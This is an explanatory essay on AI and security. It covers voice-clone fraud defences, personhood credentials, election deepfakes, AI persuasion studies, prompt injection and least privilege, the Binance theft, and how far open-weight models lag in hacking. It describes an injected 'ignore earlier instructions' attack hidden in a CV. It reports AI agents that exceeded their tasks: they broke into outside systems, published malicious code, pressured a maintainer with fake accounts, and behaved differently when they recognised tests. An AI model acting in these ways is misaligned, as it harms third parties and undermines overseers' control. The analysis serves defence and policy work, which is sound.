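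An experiment could show whether callback rules work as companies apply them. With permission from senior management, testers would ring finance staff at many firms with a cloned voice and request a payment to a harmless account. Before the calls, some of the firms, chosen at random, would receive a callback rule and an hour of practice. The testers could then measure how many employees followed the rule and, by comparison with the other firms, how many payments it prevented.

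### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Callback helps when both sides already know each other, but online services mostly deal with strangers. One operator can now run thousands of accounts that each write like a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows an account holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

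A person would first visit an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not already received a credential, then puts one on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone uses cryptography to prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the person's name. The website sees a code that stays the same on each visit, so it can limit each person to one account. The code is different for each website, so two websites can't compare records to work out that they share a visitor.

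The scheme doesn't detect AI. A person could obtain a credential and let a model write every post, or sell the credential to somebody else. But it would still make fake accounts expensive. An operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from 10,000 people, which would cost $200,000 at $20 each. Credentials replace some of the protection that websites used to get from the effort it took to write posts.

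People give up the most privacy when they first get a credential, because the issuer has to make sure that nobody gets two. It can check official documents, which excludes people who have none, or measure something about the body. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises, which they can't replace if somebody steals the data. Authorities in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong have each ordered it to stop, partly over how it handled such data.

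Other risks depend on how widely services demand the credential. People who object can avoid a few dating sites that ask for it, but if every forum did, a government that controlled the only issuer could shut a critic out of public discussion by refusing a credential. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers for this reason, but a person could then get a credential from each, which would loosen the limit on fake accounts. A credential also wouldn't show whether the person behind an account was honest. The criminals who robbed Arup were presumably real people and could have qualified for one.

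### Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected convincing fake videos to mislead large numbers of voters. Kapoor and Narayanan checked this in December 2024, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took 78 cases of political AI use from a database that *Wired* compiled during that year's elections around the world.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. For the deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or an impersonator, and concluded that it would usually have been affordable. They also argued that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with its message and want to believe it. For these people, a crude edit or a false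 caption on a real photograph is often enough.

The review is good evidence that AI did not transform political deception in 2024. But it covers only cases that journalists noticed, and they might have missed a highly successful fake. Its argument also depended partly on AI being rare in campaigns, and AI is no longer rare in US campaigns.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, as Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large partly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads.

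Much of this material was fairly ordinary. Some campaigns used AI pictures where they would once have bought stock footage. Others went further, and one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

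These numbers disprove the idea that campaigns would make little use of AI, but not Kapoor and Narayanan's main conclusion. Spending shows that campaigns found AI cheap or useful, but it can't show that viewers mistook a fabricated speech for a real one or voted differently as a result. A known campaign also has more to lose than an anonymous account if a fake is exposed, and its opponents will be watching. Existing defences such as libel law and hostile journalists therefore apply to it more fully.

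Researchers could measure the effect on votes by showing randomly chosen viewers different versions of the same advertisement in the weeks before an election, with real footage, labelled AI footage or unlabelled AI footage. They would then ask viewers what they believed about the candidate, and ask again after election day. If the fabricated version changed beliefs no more than an ordinary attack ad did, the 2024 conclusion would still hold despite the much heavier use of AI. The researchers would have to correct any false impression before people voted, which would limit what they could learn about votes.

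### When AI makes the argument

AI-generated arguments can still change the mind of a voter who recognises every fake. Most people accept open argument as a legitimate part of politics, so the concern is who can afford to produce a lot of it and whether its claims are true.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model, and then rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

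| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, though the improvement could have been chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

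The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved.

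People were not noticeably more likely to think their partner had lied after conversations in which more of the claims were false. This suggests that people can't be expected to filter out false claims as they arrive, which is a serious weakness in public judgement as a defence. Labelling text as AI-written may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

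In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the political experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. They also found no lasting difference in donations. All the participants had agreed to take part in paid research, whereas a voter can leave a chatbot conversation that bores them.

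Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

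The two studies are consistent if persuasion requires sustained attention to the subject. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy, so a secretly biased one has few chances to influence their views on it. Someone in an openly persuasive conversation hears the whole case at once. This is somewhat reassuring about secretly biased assistants, but less so about campaigns that can get voters to talk to a chatbot.

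A 1-point change in average opinion could also matter in a close election if one company's assistant reached tens of millions of people. But opinion on one policy is only loosely connected with voting, and a rival's assistant might shift opinion the other way. Auditors could test widely used assistants for a consistent political slant, which is easier than asking each user to notice it.

AI has therefore removed the shortage of skilled persuaders, at least in text, but campaigns still have to get people's attention, and most people's views still drift back towards where they started. A field experiment could show how much protection these two obstacles provide. Researchers would offer voters a persuasive chatbot during a real campaign, without paying them to use it, and randomly vary how often it contacted them. They would record how many people ignored it, and measure opinions and turnout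 after the election. If repeated conversations kept the effect near its initial level, the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found would offer little protection against a campaign that could keep talking to voters.

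## Can conventional security handle AI agents that are hijacked or act on their own?

The chatbots in those persuasion experiments could only talk, but many organisations now let AI agents read email, change files and run commands. An agent that goes wrong can therefore do damage directly, using access its owner gave it. An outsider may take control of the agent, or the agent may pursue its task in ways nobody authorised. Security teams have long dealt with hijacked programs and disloyal employees, and many of their methods apply to agents. The dispute is about whether those methods work well enough, and how long they will continue to do so.

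### Text that turns into a command

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An employer asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV, and the model does so. The candidate didn't need a login to the employer's system. The same attack could do far more harm with an agent, because an agent that can send files might send them to whoever wrote the hidden text.

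David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote the article in December 2025 because many experienced security professionals were confusing this attack with an older one, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might build a command from a phrase that means "find the customer named" followed by whatever a visitor types into a box. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may carry it out. Attackers have copied and altered whole databases this way.

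Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database puts the text into the gap and treats it as data, such as a name, however the visitor worded it. The fix works against every attack of this kind because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

A language model has no such gap. The employer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or mark where the outside text begins and ends. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the CV can still influence the model as an instruction would. Blocking suspicious phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.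 David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI took a similar view of its own browser agent that month, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Partial protection is weaker than it sounds because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent ignores 99 out of every 100 hidden instructions, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

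Engineers can build a firmer boundary outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of information may go. A malicious email can still distort the summary of that email, but it can't add a step to the plan. This design works well for tasks with predictable steps, but less well when the agent must read something before choosing its next step, as it often must when researching a topic or fixing a program.

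Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s. It peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safe methods became the normal way to build a website and the attacks became rare. David C worries that companies are now adding AI to most of their software just as carelessly. This time, there may be no complete fix for them to adopt.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

David C advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limiting the damage. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so ordinary software has to restrict what the model can do.

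David C recommends a simple version of the principle of least privilege, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from someone should have no more access than that person has. A stranger who emails a company can't open its payroll, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open it either. The rule protects the payroll even if the email hijacks the agent.

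The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, applies the principle to office assistants. An assistant that summarises documents does not need access to the whole customer database or the ability to send files to any address. Lee recommends separate permissions for reading and changing records, and for drafting and sending messages. He also notes that a valid login shows only who has connected. A company's own agent will still pass every login check when an attacker's text is steering it, so the company also has to check whether the agent is carrying out an assigned task.

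These measures are old, and they should limit the harm whether or not anyone solves prompt injection. But agents are useful largely because of what they can access, so restricting them makes them less useful. An assistant that can't send email leaves its owner to send every message. One that asks permission for each step may ask 200 times a day, and most people would soon stop reading the requests. A company can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, but someone has to decide which actions those are and update the list as the agent takes on new work. David C accepts that for some jobs the remaining risk will be too high to use a language model at all.

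### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance published an initial account of its investigation five days later. The steps below come from descriptions of that account in The Jerusalem Post's report *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* and in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). The last column lists known measures that might have stopped each step.

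| When | What happened | A known measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software | Allow installation only from an approved source |
| September | A fake employer offered a second engineer a job interview and set an "assignment" containing malicious code | Run outside code only on a disposable virtual machine |
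| 20 October | The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers | Limit what the tool can reach on any one engineer's behalf |
| 29 October | The attackers used a third engineer's computer to take the money | Require separate approval for large withdrawals |

Binance noticed the June break-in, replaced the computer and changed the affected logins. But by then the attackers had learned who worked on the team responsible for its cryptocurrency wallets.

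Ori Segal, who runs a security company called Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. Segal said the others were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that "none of it required a model". The attackers may still have used one. Lee, writing the day before Binance published its findings, thought they had probably used AI hacking tools, but nobody had confirmed it. Neither Landymore nor The Jerusalem Post describes a prompt injection. The attackers were working from an engineer's compromised computer, so they may have used the AI tool just as that engineer could.

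If Segal is right, the case strongly supports the view that existing defences would have been enough had Binance applied them. According to Lee, Binance said that the attackers exploited a weakness in its system for approving transactions and that its private keys, the secret codes that control the cryptocurrency, had not leaked. A second approval from a different person on a different computer would have worked as well against an attacker with an AI tool as against one with a stolen password, unless the attacker had also compromised the second computer.

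AI plays a larger part in Binance's own explanation. Binance had applied least privilege since a breach in 2019, keeping departments separate under strict access rules. Yi He, the company's co-chief executive, said in late November that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that He thought the overly broad access might have contributed to the theft, and that the final technical cause was still unknown. Other companies are also under pressure to relax least privilege to get more out of AI, because an agent with narrow permissions keeps stopping to ask for more.

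The company has responded with familiar security measures. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that it has rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. It is also limiting employees to the information their jobs require, adding sandboxes to company devices and bringing in three outside firms to audit its security.

Segal also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview, because an engineer who suspects that an interview was a trap can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. After the theft, Binance tested its staff with simulated phishing and other tricks. Seven people failed, and InternetUA reports that each received a serious warning and was told they could lose their job if they failed again. The warnings may make employees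 more careful, but they could also make the next victim slower to speak up.

### Agents that went beyond their task

The agents in the other incidents of 2026 acted without being hijacked. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems on their own. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and it eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected.

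*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the first three incidents. One model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Alspach writes that the models "managed to escape", but according to Anthropic, the way out was already open.

Network isolation, a conventional measure, would have been enough to protect outsiders if it had not failed. A model on a network with no route to the internet can't reach another organisation's database, even if it is wrong about its surroundings. Supervision also failed. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed those records. An alarm on unexpected outgoing traffic would have given staff a chance to notice the incident at the time.

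These events were rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company would expect about 43 such runs in every million, which is still too many if it runs millions of tests.

The AISI incident was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

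In this case the agents were deliberately not isolated, and supervision partly worked. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was happening. The agents had already acted by then, so the alarm limited the incident but did not prevent it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and redesigned the tests, with help from the NCSC. Limiting the agents to a short list of permitted websites would probably have prevented most of the harm, but it would also have made the test less like a real attack.

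In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent was an outsider to the portal, so the portal's access controls should have stopped it, as they should stop a human intruder. Stronger controls might have been enough, depending on how it got in. The delay was a failure of supervision or reporting, because either OpenAI didn't notice the breach or nobody passed the news on.

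Better security alone would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents at Anthropic and AISI to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its own four cases, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A professional penetration tester who found signs of a real company's data would normally stop and call someone. If the models had done the same, the configuration mistake would not have led to a break-in. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, which matters because an agent that leaves an honest record is much easier to supervise.

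### How far an agent resembles an insider

Companies already have to guard against people who misuse legitimate access, such as a bank clerk who looks up an ex-partner's account. They limit what each employee can open, keep logs of who opened what, and separate duties so that no one person can both request and approve a payment. An AI agent also works inside the company with access the company gave it, so many security specialists treat it as a new kind of insider.

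Limiting access works well for agents too, and may even be easier than it is for employees. An employee usually keeps the same permissions for months, whereas a company can give an agent access to one folder for ten minutes. Logs can also be more complete, since software can record every command an agent issues, but reviewing them is difficult. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. No human team could have read that many, so log review, a long-established security measure, now depends partly on the kind of system it is meant to check.

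Separation of duties works for AI agents only if the two parties are independent. Two copies of one model have the same training and weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that hijacks the first may well hijack the second. It is safer to have a person, a fixed rule or a quite different model give the second approval.

A company can also test an agent in a way it could never test an employee, by putting copies of it into the same situation hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes AISI doing this with the July scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Asking an agent about its principles is therefore a poor way to vet it.

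The penalties that deter employees do not work on AI agents. Most employees who could steal from their employer don't, partly because they might lose their job, their reputation or their freedom. An agent has no salary and can't go to prison. Its owner can switch it off, but this deters the agent only if it anticipates being switched off and avoids the forbidden act as a result. It might equally learn to avoid getting caught. A developer can try to train the harmful behaviour away, and newer Claude models did attack less often in AISI's replays, but training changes the agent's inclinations rather than deterring it.

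The law can still deter the people responsible. Lee points out that under Korean data protection law a company can't escape its duties by blaming an AI system, or by having bought it from a famous supplier. The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to restrict and monitor their agents. It does less when an agent misbehaves even though its owner took every reasonable precaution, and nothing when the agent is run by an unidentifiable criminal.

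Deterrence has limits with human attackers too. North Korean hackers are largely out of reach of American courts, so after the Binance theft the authorities and companies focused on stopping them from spending the money. InternetUA reports that token issuers froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. More than $600 million passed through a service called THORChain, which kept processing such transactions after the FBI asked its operators to block them. Taking away the profit might discourage a thief who can't be prosecuted, but it wouldn't deter an agent that broke into a system only to finish a task.

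The other big difference is speed. A dishonest clerk who copies 100 records an hour has 800 after an eight-hour shift. An agent that copies 100 a second has 360,000 after one hour, so a team that catches the agent eight times as fast as the clerk still loses 450 times as many records. Rate limits, an old measure, restore some of the time that defenders used to get from human slowness. A limit of 100 records an hour on every account, human or AI, would cut the agent's total for that hour to 100. Such limits also remove much of the speed that made the agent worth having, and an owner who runs 1,000 agents has to apply one limit to their combined total.

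### Controls that were missing and controls that were beaten

People who trust conventional security can point out that neither Anthropic's models nor the ones AISI tested had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic's connection was open by mistake, and AISI's was open on purpose. The security experts in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) concluded that organisations need stronger operational and identity controls. Australia's cyber security agency has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. On this view, the main task is to apply known measures properly, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's belief that human oversight and downstream defences can contain AI systems.

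The incidents give less reason to expect that anyone will apply these defences properly. The organisations involved know as much about the dangers of AI agents as anybody, yet they left agents connected, missed a break-in for months or took three months to report one. Ordinary companies are unlikely to do better.

People who doubt that these measures will last argue that they could fail even when applied carefully. Most barriers are software, with flaws that a capable agent could find, and the best models have already got through a carefully defended test network. An agent that couldn't find a flaw might persuade an employee to give it more access, as a human fraudster would. AISI, which helps to design such controls, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the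 most advanced systems, and that risks were now appearing during development.

Both sides could be right about different measures. Disconnecting an agent from the network, or never giving it a password, works as well against a capable agent as against a weak one. Monitoring, filtering and human approval are more likely to weaken as agents improve, because each depends on someone or something recognising a harmful action. But a useful agent needs a network connection, so its owner has to rely at least partly on these three measures. Companies will depend on them more as they hand over more work to agents.

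Incident reports could show whether conventional security is keeping up with AI agents if they sorted failures by cause. A control can be missing, as at AISI, or badly set up, as at Anthropic's partner, or an agent can defeat one that was in place and working. If nearly all incidents continue to fall into the first two categories as models improve, conventional security still works and the problem is how people apply it. A growing share in the third would mean that more capable agents are overcoming these defences. The Medicare breach is hard to classify without a public account of how the portal was protected.

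Experiments could give an earlier warning. Testers would set up isolated environments to the ordinary professional standard, have each new model try to escape, and record how many succeed. They would also plant hidden malicious instructions for agents with normal office permissions, and compare the harm that results when those permissions are broad and when they are narrow. The amount of harm matters more than how often the agent is fooled, because least privilege is meant to limit the harm even when the agent is fooled.

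Even if 1,000 attempts produce no escape, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 escapes in a million runs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In AISI's replays, the newer Claude models that attacked less also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Testers can check by comparing their results with logs of real work, but only the companies have those logs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power even to make developers share their models. For now, this evidence therefore depends on what companies choose to hand over.

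## Can defenders adapt before attackers get the same tools?

AI companies usually learn what a new model can do some months before most people can run one like it. In the meantime, defenders can fix software, install updates and prepare for the attacks that will follow. How much this helps depends on how long the delay lasts and how quickly ordinary organisations act.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time defenders have to adapt an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee that attackers will soon have a capability, and ends when models with that capability are widely available.

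The buffer ends because old capabilities get cheaper. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A government that only wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch the few companies with huge computing clusters. If it wants to keep terrorists from getting AI help with smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as models that can give that help get cheaper to train. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to check anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

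Toner therefore opposes trying to block a capability's spread indefinitely, but supports short delays that lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start earlier. Toner thought in April 2025 that test results were already enough to forecast clearly that models would help novices make known pathogens, so defenders should have been working on that threat by then.

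The buffer may still be too short if several new threats arrive at once, or if power companies find it too hard to overhaul their security. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Measures for each stage of a harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for deciding how to use the time available to adapt. They assume that the AI exists and attackers have it. They then trace a harm from the use of the AI, through the first damage, to the wider consequences, and look for a measure that would act before each stage. One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

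| What happens | Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal sends the emails | Avoidance, which makes the attempt harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private; prosecute offenders |
| An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence, which makes the attempt fail | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; let few people open the files, and only with a colleague's approval |
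| A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon | Remedy, which limits the consequences | Keep some false documents among the real ones; give engineers less reason to go and work for that state |

The false documents make the stolen files less reliable. The last measure works because documents seldom contain everything needed to build a weapon, so the buyer may also need people with tacit knowledge.

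Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. This took decades for smoking, even after the harm was widely understood. For an AI capability, defenders would have to complete the cycle at least once before attackers get the same capability.

### How far behind open-weight models are

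Defenders' head start in hacking ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model has the same capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks and comparing the release dates of models that did equally well. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On longer attacks against cyber ranges, it was almost seven months behind.

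In October, Barry made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from new ranges with stronger security.

| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
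| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |

In the December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in June. Neither completed the hardest range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now run it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

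GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's Zero Energy network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one will match Astra between March and June 2027. Some attackers won't have to wait, because they can steal an approved user's account or jailbreak a closed model.

Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those whom AI companies have not approved for early access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. But it quotes a critic of open release who says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

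Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a little time by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but few large organisations could replace an old server in that time.

### Three hours and 243 days

To show how far behind defenders are, Healey compares the three hours attackers now take to first exploit a flaw after its disclosure with the 243 days organisations take on average to patch. The two figures come from very different kinds of data, so the eight-month gap between them may not be attackers' actual lead.

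The three-hour figure probably comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, the site uses 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits from public databases, and the median time to exploitation was 771 days in 2018, 84 days in 2021 and four hours in 2024. Another summary of the same data, also called *Zero Day Clock*, gives 56 days for 2024 and nine hours for 2026. The two summaries probably use different kinds of average, so any single figure should be treated with caution. Both show a steep fall.

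The clock counts only publicly disclosed flaws that somebody is known to have exploited, as Tom's Hardware explains. Three hours is therefore not how long a typical flaw stays safe. The latest year also looks worse than it will later, because the data doesn't yet include flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2027.

Some attacks come before disclosure, when there may be no patch to install. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploited nearly 30% of the flaws in its 2025 count on or before the day they were officially listed, up from 24% the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* notes that some of these flaws had already appeared in a public advisory, so defenders sometimes had a warning.

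The 243 days come from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). This is the half-life of flaws that scanners find in organisations' applications, meaning the time organisations take to fix half of them, and it is down from 252 days in 2025. Flaws in third-party components have a half-life of 358 days. The study covers 1.6 million applications, according to Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which presents the same research.

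So the 243-day figure mostly describes programmers working through a backlog that includes many minor flaws and flaws that no attacker has ever looked at. It is not the time a hospital takes to install a Windows update. Subtracting three hours from 243 days therefore doesn't measure anything. It would be more useful to take a single flaw and compare how long after the fix becomes public the first attack comes with how long the fix takes to be installed.

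Faster exploitation has also not yet caused a proportional rise in damage, according to a briefing that *Zero Day Clock* quotes. Many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen logins, deception or compromised suppliers. The NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026 similarly found that most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen logins or deception, according to *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026).

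### Fixes that reveal the flaw

When a security fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated yet. This used to take a skilled specialist days or weeks. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI tool designed to do this.

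*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can do this. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so its fixes are visible before users receive them. The researchers gave the model the fixes that were public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. For every version, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

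The researchers spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments before the attacks became that cheap. Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it. Layered protection therefore still helps, although a stronger model might have broken into Chrome.

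Keeping a program's code secret gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic had the model Mythos Preview work from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public. The model turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

Developers usually protect users by keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes how this failed for a small open-source program in August. Minutes after Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix, somebody was probing the developer's own web server for that flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that an AI agent could work out the attack from a rough idea of the flaw.

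Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that even this may be too slow, and recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. Browsers update themselves, so the developer controls nearly all the delay. On a factory control system, a fix that the developer releases within a day may still wait months for an engineer to install it.

### What defenders have done with the time

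Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a lead. Its partners, which include Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, received Mythos Preview about seven months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

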